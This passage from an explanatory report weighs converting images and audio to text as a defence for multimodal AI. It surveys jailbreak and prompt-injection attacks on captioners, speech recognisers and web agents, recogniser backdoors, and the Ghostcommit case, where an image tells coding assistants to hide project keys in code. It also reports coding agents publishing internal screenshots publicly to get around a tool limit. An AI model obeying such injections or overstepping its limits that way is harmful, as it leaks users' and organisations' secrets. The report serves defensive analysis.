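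The method relies on models recognising that their answers are harmful even when they failed to refuse the request. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, classified 1,000 of its own answers as safe or unsafe with over 95% accuracy.

On images that combined a generated scene with harmful words, ECSO raised LLaVA's share of harmless answers from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper prints a starting average of 32.1%, but its eight category results average 48.8%, which also fits the 37.6-point gain it reports.)

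Removing the image accounts for only part of ECSO's benefit. On 1,110 harmful typed requests paired with ordinary photographs, ECSO raised the share of harmless responses by 71.3 points to 91.8%. When Gou and colleagues kept the image in the last step, the share was still 85.6%. About 65 of the 71 points came from other parts of the method, such as the caption and the instruction to be harmless. Removing the image mattered more when the harmful content was in the picture.

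Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found something similar on newer models in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*. They typed harmful requests disguised as programming or logic problems. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the programming version succeeded 83% of the time both with and without ECSO. When they attached an unrelated image, ECSO cut the rate to 10%, and a blank image worked almost as well. Captioning a blank image can't reveal a harmful request, so the benefit probably came from an extra safety step that the image triggered.

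In Gou and colleagues' tests, ECSO rarely reached the captioning step on harmless requests, because the models wrongly flagged only 0% to 4.6% of their answers. Scores on visual tasks hardly changed, but the models gave most of those answers with the image present, so the scores are weak evidence that captions can replace images.

The method is also a poor defence against prompt injection, because the model bases its first answer on the original image. If instructions hidden in the image make the model recommend a particular product, the model may judge that answer harmless, and the user will receive it unchanged.

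### Checking the text while the model keeps the image

In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) put a text-only language model in front of a multimodal one. The text model checks the typed request, either alone or with a caption of the image. If the request passes, the multimodal model answers it using the image.

Captions helped some checkers much more than others. On images of harmful words, adding captions lowered the share of attacks that got past Llama 3.1 8B from 77.7% to 38.3%, but only from 87.6% to 86.7% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. For Qwen2.5, on a different test set, the measured rate rose from 11.1% to 79.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute this rise to their scoring program, which missed many of Qwen2.5's refusals because they didn't contain the standard phrases it searched for.

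That scoring method can easily mislead, so all these figures are uncertain. When Guo and colleagues told models to answer as usual and then add "I'm sorry", the measured attack success rate fell almost to zero.

False refusals were a bigger problem for the rival defences in the study. Models with extra safety training or a protective prompt often refused even to describe a harmless image. On two versions of LLaVA-1.5, the text check balanced blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones better than extra safety training did.

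A more elaborate check can give very low attack success rates on older models. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) extracts the words from an image, has GPT-4o describe processed copies of it, and asks the protected model to judge all this text together with the request. Attacks on MiniGPT-4 then succeeded less than 1.7% of the time on a standard test. GPT-4o is much stronger than MiniGPT-4, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o reading the images better. The system also skips the check when a request doesn't resemble known attacks and looks enough like known harmless requests, which gives an adaptive attacker an obvious way to try to avoid it.

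### Training a model to caption first

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCap*, trained models to write a caption that exposes any danger in the image and then answer. During training, a judge gives each answer a usefulness score u and a risk score h, both from 0 to 5, and the answer earns a reward of

u × 0.35ʰ.

A fully useful answer gets a reward of 5 if it carries no risk, but only about 0.6 if its risk score is 2. The caption gets a separate reward. A text-only model answers the same question from the caption alone, and the caption gets points for detail only if that answer matches the main model's on whether the situation is safe. A caption that leaves out the danger should therefore get no points when the main model detects the danger.

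The table gives average scores on five safety tests, where higher is safer. "Base" models have not had the usual training to follow instructions. In the last column, a separate text-only model, Qwen3-4B, answers from captions written by the untrained model.

| Model | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, caption first | Trained, caption first | Text-only answer from caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
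| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.2 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 35.0 | 41.7 | 45.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.0 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 38.3 | 40.4 | 59.4 | 42.8 |

Ma and colleagues report that training improves safety by 3.7 to 19.0 points when the trained and untrained models both write a caption first. Compared with untrained models that answer without a caption, the two instruction-trained models, which are closer to what developers deploy, show no benefit. The 4B model's score is unchanged, and the 2B model's is about 5 points lower. The Base models gain 10 and 21 points.

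Training did not noticeably reduce visual ability. Compared with the untrained models' direct answers, the average score on six visual tests rose by 3.4 points for Qwen3.5-2B and changed by less than 0.3 points for the other three models.

### When the caption leaves out the danger

Only the last column of the table tests text-only answering, and the results are poor. For Qwen3.5-4B, the safety score falls from 57.0 to 39.4 when a text-only model answers from the caption. The drop is largest, from 78.1 to 45.9, on a test where the typed request looks harmless and the danger is in the image.

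A caption is a summary, so the captioner has to choose which details to include. Someone might upload a photograph of grapes and ask whether a dog can eat them. The caption "a bowl of fruit on a table" is accurate, but it omits that the fruit is grapes, which are poisonous to dogs. A caption can also omit the object or small label that makes a request harmful. Showing the captioner the user's question helps, but the captioner can still miss a detail or fail to recognise its importance.

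Missing details may not explain the whole drop, because the text-only model was also older and had different safety training. With captions from a trained model, switching the answering model from Qwen3-4B to the larger Qwen3-14B raised the safety score by 4.7 points. The safety of text-only answering therefore depends on the answering model's refusals as well as on the caption.

### Attacking the captioner

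An attacker who controls the caption can put words into the answering model's input without adding visible text to the image. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested this on agents that browse shopping, classified-ad and discussion sites for a user. The attacker was another user of the site, such as a seller, who could change one of their own images by at most 16 colour steps per pixel. The image filled less than 5% of the page. The attacker's goals included making the agent choose a particular item or leave a comment.

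The agent used GPT-4o and always received a screenshot of the page. In some versions it also received captions of the images.

| Captions | Attacker's access | Captions carrying the attacker's message (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a separate open captioner | Captioner's weights | 92 | 31 |
| From GPT-4o itself | None to GPT-4o's weights | 38 | 19 |
| None | None to GPT-4o's weights | – | 10 |

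Using the open captioner tripled the attack success rate compared with using no captions, but the attacker could also use the captioner's weights to compute the image. The last two rows are a fairer test of captioning itself, because in both the attacker computed the image on other models. Adding captions still nearly doubled the rate. One likely reason is that the captioner processed the manipulated image on its own, while in the screenshot the image was a small part of a large page.

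The agent acted on only 31 of the 92 corrupted captions from the open captioner, about a third. It could compare the captions with the screenshot, which a text-only model couldn't do.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o caption each image separately and replace any text that disagreed. This cut the success of attacks on the open captioner to nearly zero. But an attacker could target GPT-4o's captions instead, and 38% of those carried the attacker's message in the earlier test.

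More recently, Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, altered only 7 of the 577 patches in an image and made BLIP, an open captioner from 2022, produce a chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time. The same changes worked on many images. However, the attack required BLIP's weights, and the target captions were short phrases such as "a picture of a balloon". An instruction to an agent would be longer and probably harder to produce.

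Current commercial models can also describe manipulated images wrongly. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that images altered to resemble a different picture had success rates of 76% on GPT-6 Luna, 98% on Grok 4.7 and 95% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. An earlier version of the attack reached only 24% on GPT-6 Luna. An attacker who makes a captioner describe the wrong picture has less control than one who can dictate a sentence, but could still hide a dangerous object from a text check or misrepresent a product.

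An attacker can target the caption in ECSO too. Zhang, Guan and colleagues attached an image whose caption would include an instruction not to refuse. This raised the programming attack's success rate on GPT-4o mini from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% without any defence. The test used 50 requests. Many of the successes were incomplete code with little practical use, so ECSO still gave substantial protection against this attack.

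### Attacking the speech recogniser

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker with a recogniser's weights can choose the transcript. For a recording x and a target phrase t, they searched for a change δ that solves

minimise |δ|² + c × ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to a limit on the loudness of δ,

where ℓ measures how far the recogniser is from transcribing t, and c sets how much that matters compared with keeping the change small. They repeatedly lowered the loudness limit until they could find no solution.

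The attack worked every time on DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, for 100 recordings with ten target phrases each. On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. Carlini and Wagner also altered classical music so that DeepSpeech transcribed it as a chosen sentence, and altered real speech so that the transcript was empty. They could insert up to 50 characters per second, so a five-second clip could carry a 250-character instruction. They tested only sound files, not sound played through a loudspeaker.

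DeepSpeech is out of date, but newer recognisers have similar weaknesses. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open recogniser, copes well with ordinary noise, but *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes it as highly vulnerable to changes computed to fool it. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) discusses a short sound that stops Whisper transcribing many different recordings when an attacker adds it to the start. In a text-only system, this would only lose the user's words. With a text check, the filter could receive an empty transcript while the answering model still processes the speech, provided the sound doesn't affect that model too.

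Other attacks garble the transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words actually spoken. Insertions can push it above 100%. In one example from *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), Whisper Large turned a ten-word sentence about a walk in the park into a long passage about the Olympics, with an error rate of 250%. Ordinary random noise changed only one word.

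In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) disrupted the transcription of speech in real time. Their program transcribed the first few seconds, used a language model to predict the next words, and generated an interfering sound in about 0.6 seconds. This raised the error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, an older open speech recogniser, from 2% to 35.6%. Training the program required that recogniser's weights, and they note that weaknesses found in one recogniser don't necessarily carry over to another. The attacker also can't control what the garbled transcript says, so the attack is more useful for disrupting a service than for prompt injection.

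An attacker who can tamper with a recogniser's training has more control. *GhostWord* (2026) describes a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a particular sound activates. One defence stopped two older backdoors completely, but GhostWord still worked against it 83% to 94% of the time. GhostWord also left most of the transcript intact, so a user would be less likely to notice the attack. A developer who downloads a recogniser therefore has to trust its source as well as test it on ordinary speech.

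### What an accurate conversion leaves in place

A perfect converter would stop these attacks on captions and transcripts, but it would still pass on instructions plainly written in an image or spoken in a recording. Suppose a customer photographs a receipt with a handwritten note telling the company's assistant to approve a refund. A good caption quotes the note, so the answering model receives the instruction as text. In Wu and colleagues' tests, instructions written directly in a listing's text succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-4o, more often than any of their image attacks.

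Text does make some extra precautions easier. A developer can label the caption as untrusted, search it for commands or rephrase it before the model receives it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, though, telling the agent to ignore suspicious instructions and trust the screenshot didn't reduce the 31% attack success rate, and rephrasing the text lowered it only to 27.5%. Newer models may follow such warnings better.

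Converting images and speech to text can remove only the advantage that those formats give a jailbreak. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), a story-based jailbreak succeeded on GPT-4o's voice model 57.9% of the time when spoken and 44.4% as text. If the model treated a perfect transcript like typed text, the attack would still succeed about 44% of the time. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the typed version worked slightly better than the spoken one, so transcription could slightly help the attacker.

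### What users lose

The SafeCap experiments give some of the clearest measurements of what a caption loses. In the table, Qwen3.5-4B answers with the image, while Qwen3-4B answers from Qwen3.5-4B's caption. Neither model had SafeCap training.

| Test | Main subject | With the image | From the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | Mixed visual skills | 68.5 | 60.3 |
| BLINK | Basic visual perception | 57.1 | 51.4 |
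| MMVP | Small visual differences | 60.7 | 35.3 |
| ERQA | Reasoning about physical space | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| MMStar | Questions that require the image | 74.6 | 60.4 |
| Average | | 56.4 | 46.6 |

The average falls by nearly 10 points, and the score for small visual differences falls by 25. Some of this loss may come from an older answering model, but the pattern makes sense. A caption can easily say that a photograph shows two elephants, but it would have to be much longer to cover everything a user might ask about their positions. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, a caption that mentioned the elephants' positions led to the right answer, and a general caption led to a wrong one. Forms, charts and maps have the same problem, because their meaning often depends on where each item appears. The words extracted from a table are of little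 use if the columns get mixed up.

A transcript leaves out tone and pacing, so a panicked voice can no longer weaken the model's refusals, but the model also can't tell when a caller is frightened or joking. If two people talk at once, the transcript may leave one of them out or attribute a remark to the wrong person. The recogniser can record speaker names and times, but it may get these wrong too.

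Conversion also adds delay and expense. ECSO uses two model calls for an answer that passes its check and four for one that doesn't. Captioning every image on a web page is even slower, and 70% of the pages in Wu and colleagues' tests contained more than ten images. A developer can avoid some of that work by captioning only the images relevant to the user's task, but choosing them may require another model to process the page first.

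## What have developers restricted in their products, and at what cost?

In the best-documented cases, developers have delayed images or audio, blocked them from certain sources, or limited what a model can do after receiving them, rather than removing them permanently. Most of these cases come from OpenAI, which publishes its reasons and some of its test results. These cases don't show how many attacks the restrictions prevented, because measuring that would require comparing the same product with and without the restriction.

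### Releasing text first

GPT-4 could already process images when OpenAI announced it in March 2023, but most customers received only text input. OpenAI first tried image input with Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people and people with low vision understand their surroundings, and released it more widely about six months later as GPT-4V. In the system card for that release, OpenAI wrote that multimodal models have a larger "risk surface" than text models, and that combining vision with language can create new capabilities. It used the early-access period to learn about safety problems while image input had few users.

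Image input also needed safeguards that a text product doesn't. OpenAI used software to extract text from uploaded images, then checked that text for harmful requests, as it did with what users typed. According to Galileo's *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers*, GPT-4V had more than 1,000 early testers and refused 97.2% of requests for illicit instructions. That rate doesn't show how the model would handle attacks invented after its release. The text check also misses words that the model can read but the extraction software can't, a gap that Cisco's researchers later described.

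OpenAI followed a similar order with GPT‑4o, releasing text and image input in May 2024 and saying that the audio features still needed work on infrastructure, usability and safety. Many of the audio risks it described concerned the model's own voice, such as imitating a real person, so OpenAI limited the model to preset voices. The audio delay is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI saw manipulated recordings as a major danger.

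### Keeping web images out of ChatGPT

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who face advanced attacks, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting's purpose as reducing data theft through prompt injection. OpenAI first offered the setting only on plans for organisations and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

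An injection that steals data has to get through three stages, so its chance of success is

P(theft) = P(arrives) × P(model obeys | arrives) × P(data gets out | model obeys).

Switching off image inputs lowers the first factor for injections in images, while Lockdown Mode mainly lowers the last. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It may also stop displaying images in ordinary answers or retrieving them from the web.

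Images are a risk partly because loading them can leak data. To display an image from a website, a browser must request it from the site's server. If an injection makes the model include an image whose web address contains private information, the request sends that information to the server's owner. Blocking the request prevents the leak even if the model has obeyed the injection.

Users can still upload images and other files in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's help page for the setting warns that an injection in an uploaded file or a saved web page can change ChatGPT's answer, which is enough for an attacker who wants a wrong answer rather than stolen data. In Clusmann and colleagues' tests, words planted in medical images made GPT-4o miss most of the lesions. Lockdown Mode would not stop this attack if a doctor uploaded such a scan, because the attack doesn't require any data to leave the system.

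The setting disables live browsing, the Deep Research and Agent features, and ChatGPT's ability to download files for analysis. Search results can be out of date. On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps where these conflict with its protections. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app in an organisation's workspace. Administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow, which gives organisations more choice but also more chances to make a mistake. OpenAI advises against allowing any untrusted apps. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky than writing to one, because writing can put information where an attacker might see it. Reading still gives the model sensitive data that an attacker could try to extract through prompt injection.

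### Limiting what a voice model can do

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, so users can interrupt it. OpenAI limited what the model can do rather than its audio input. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that the model can't run code and has few tools of its own, which greatly limits its cybersecurity risk.

However, GPT-Live can pass complex work to OpenAI's other models. OpenAI says the safeguards of the model that does the work then apply. Those safeguards help if the model recognises a harmful request, but a spoken injection might also reach a more capable model this way. As with captions and transcripts, the protection then depends partly on what GPT-Live passes on.

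OpenAI tested GPT-Live with this delegation in place. For one set of tests, it wrote difficult requests, converted them to speech and gave the model the recordings. GPT-Live did at least as well as the previous voice models in every category. For another set, OpenAI chose real conversations that the older models had handled badly, from users who had agreed to share them. GPT-Live generally did as well or better on these. The larger GPT-Live model's score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, and the smaller model's score for sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95, but neither change was statistically significant.

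The two tests cover different risks. OpenAI transcribed the real recordings before generating the model's responses, so this test may have lost the speakers' accents, emotion and background noise. The synthetic test used sound, but its requests came from written safety policies. Testers also tried manipulated audio on the model without its external safeguards. OpenAI reports that its fixes for the problems testers found still worked in later rounds, but gives no success rate for the audio attacks.

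GPT-Live also has filters that check the conversation as it happens and can interrupt an answer, play a safety message or end the call. A voice filter may act only after the model has said part of a harmful answer aloud, whereas a filter for typed chat can check a complete answer before the user receives any of it.

In its launch announcement, which a forum reposted as *OpenAI News*, OpenAI said that GPT-Live didn't yet support video or screen sharing but that the company planned to add them soon. It gave no security reason for leaving them out. ChatGPT users could still get both features by switching to the older voice modes, so the restriction applied only to the new model.

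A company may also restrict a model's inputs because of how it divides its products. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images, but not audio, as inputs for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI flagship released two months later. A developer using the model directly would not have to defend against raw audio, but a voice product built around it would still need something to process speech.

OpenAI's published image tests are less detailed than its voice tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as earlier ones when harmful requests combined text and images. OpenAI had dropped two older image tests, for illicit activity and attack planning, because its general tests of forbidden content already covered those harms. That may be reasonable, but a general test can hide a weakness specific to images unless OpenAI reports the image results separately.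 OpenAI describes its prompt injection test as placing instructions in the output of connected tools, and doesn't mention images there.

### An image that the reviewers skipped

Restricting one component can leave another exposed. In July 2026, researchers demonstrated this with Ghostcommit, a prompt injection against AI coding assistants. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* names them as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City.

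The attack begins with a pull request, a proposed change to a software project, that adds a PNG image and a text file of coding conventions. The text file includes an instruction for AI assistants to open the image. Only the image contains the harmful instructions. Human reviewers usually don't open it, and AI review tools such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skip images by default. Later, a developer asks a coding assistant for something unrelated. The assistant reads the conventions, opens the image and follows its instructions to copy the project's passwords and access keys into the code in disguised form. If the developer publishes the code, the attacker can recover the passwords and keys.

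The coding assistant read the image, but the review tools in effect read only text. This protected them from the instructions in the image but also prevented them from warning anyone. The tools' developers may have skipped images to save time or money rather than for security, but the result was the same. A project would be safer if its review tool could read everything the coding assistant can, or if the assistant were limited to what the review tool had checked.

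The coding tool around the model made a large difference. *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (Malwarebytes, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet followed the instructions in Cursor and Antigravity but refused them in Anthropic's Claude Code, where every other model the researchers tried also refused. In Claude Code, Sonnet read the instructions and objected to them, so the protection came from a refusal rather than from blocking the image. A differently worded attack might get past it.

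If the coding assistant had blocked images, the attacker could have put the instructions in the text file instead, but reviewers would then have had a chance to notice them. That benefit depends on whether anyone reviews the text. The researchers examined 6,480 pull requests from 300 active public projects and found that 73% of those accepted had received no substantive review from a person or a program. For those projects, moving the instructions into text might have made little difference, although a pull request from a stranger that changes an assistant's instructions may get more attention than average.

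A developer could also restrict images by source, letting the assistant open pictures that its user attaches but not ones that a project file refers to. This would preserve common uses, such as showing the assistant a design to copy, but the assistant couldn't open the diagrams that some projects' documentation relies on.

### When a restriction stops applying

Software that rejects image files can still let in pictures inside other files. A PDF or slide deck can contain photographs, and a scanned PDF may consist entirely of images. Some systems also turn each page of a document into an image so that the model can use its layout.

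Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, perhaps to open a live web page, and that chat then loses the protection. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. An organisation that turns on Lockdown Mode for its staff could wrongly assume it covers the coding tools too.

Adding a feature later can undermine the original tests. OpenAI says it will reassess GPT-Live's cybersecurity safeguards before giving it more tools. It should do the same before adding video, because a camera would expose the model to other people's signs and screens. Changes elsewhere in the system can also undermine the tests. If OpenAI replaces the model to which GPT-Live delegates, the product will no longer use the combination tested in July, even if the voice model hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate system card for a later version, GPT-Live-1.1,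 so the company publishes new safety documents for at least some updates.

Users and AI agents can also work around a missing feature. This caused a leak that the security company Glow discovered in 2026, although the missing feature was for sending images rather than receiving them. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that the command-line program of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, could add text to a pull request but not attach a picture. When developers asked coding agents for before-and-after screenshots, some agents created a new public page, put the images there and linked to it.

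Glow found over 13,000 internal images from more than 300 organisations. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports the same total. The images included customer billing records and unreleased features. In 93% of cases, they were under an employee's personal account, where checks of the company's own pages would not find them. Programs that search code for leaked passwords read only text, so they also missed the images.

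The leak shows what can happen when a task requires images and the approved tool can't handle them. A private, approved way to share the images would have removed the agents' reason to publish them. Employees whose company assistant rejects scans might similarly upload confidential documents to a personal account elsewhere. GitHub's program wasn't enforcing a security rule, though, so the leak doesn't show that security restrictions commonly backfire.

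### What users lose

How much a restriction hurts users depends mostly on whether they have another way to provide the information. Blind users often don't, because they can't type a description of a letter they need read or a dial they need checked. The AI feature in Be My Eyes would serve no purpose without image input, and according to Galileo, it was already serving more than half a million blind and low-vision people.

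We can compare this cost with the harm prevented. Let q be the share of images that carry an attack, Δ the reduction in the attack success rate, H the harm from one successful attack and b the average benefit that users lose per image. The restriction is worthwhile if

q × Δ × H > b.

Suppose one image in 10,000 carries an attack, and blocking images lowers the attack's success rate by 25 percentage points. Blocking is then worthwhile only if the harm from a successful attack is at least 40,000 times the benefit of an ordinary image. These numbers are invented, but the calculation suggests why the same restriction can make sense in one product and not in another. A coding assistant rarely needs pictures that strangers add to a project, and a stolen access key can do great damage. A blind person may benefit from nearly every photograph, and the model may have no access to their passwords.

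Scanned documents fall somewhere in between, because software can convert most of them to text, but small errors still matter. If a program reads each character correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it reads a ten-digit account number correctly with probability p¹⁰. That is about 90% at 99% accuracy, and about 43% at 92%, the accuracy that Song and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on blurry text at 60 DPI. Real errors tend to cluster in the worst parts of a scan, so the average error rate is an imperfect guide to whether a particular number was read correctly. For important figures, a developer could show the user the original next to the extracted text, but this takes the user's time and doesn't help someone who can't see the page.

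Text conversion is much less suitable for medical images. A caption of a scan is useful only if it mentions the abnormality, so the captioning model would have to make the diagnosis itself. It might be better for a hospital to let the model see the image and require a doctor to examine it independently of the model's answer, although this would reduce the time the model saves.

### Page text or screenshots for web agents

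An agent that uses websites can receive the text of each page, a screenshot or both. Screenshots show the layout, pictures and buttons much as a person would see them. Page text, which comes from the site's code, works well for articles and simple forms but may leave out the contents of a map or a button with only an icon. Many desktop programs provide no usable text, so an agent that controls a whole computer usually depends on screenshots.

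Screenshots also have a predictable cost. Under Anthropic's scheme of 28×28-pixel patches, a screenshot of 1280×800 pixels uses

⌈1280/28⌉ × ⌈800/28⌉ = 46 × 29 = 1,334 tokens.

A task with 20 screenshots would use 26,680 tokens. Page text can be much shorter or much longer, depending on the site, so switching to text doesn't always save money.

Website code and screenshots can both contain instructions that the user doesn't see. Code can include text that never appears on the screen. A screenshot leaves that text out, but it can include lettering too faint for a person to notice. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* discusses vulnerabilities of this kind that the security team at Brave, a browser company, found in Perplexity's Comet and other browsers with built-in AI assistants. The Brave team considers prompt injection a problem for this whole category of browser. An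 assistant that can act in a browser where the user is signed in to a bank or email account could expose that account.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, instructions in a listing's text worked more often than manipulated images, so giving the agent only page text would not have stopped the more successful attack. But the comparison favored text, because the attackers could write anything in the listing but could only slightly change one small picture. Large, readable words in the picture might have worked better.

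A fairer test would run the same model on the same tasks twice, once with page text and once with screenshots, with the same visible instruction on the page both times. It would also need to measure how many tasks the agent completes without an attack. An agent that can't find the right button may fail at the attacker's task for the same reason it fails at the user's, so a low attack success rate could reflect poor ability rather than security.

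Developers can also use page text by default and take a screenshot only when a step requires one. If three of the 20 steps need screenshots, image tokens fall from 26,680 to about 4,000, and an attacker who relies on images has three opportunities instead of 20. But a malicious site could leave important information out of its text to make the agent take a screenshot. If the agent decides when to take one, an attacker could also insert an instruction to do so in the page text. The software could prevent both by allowing screenshots only on sites the user has approved, but this would interrupt the user more often.
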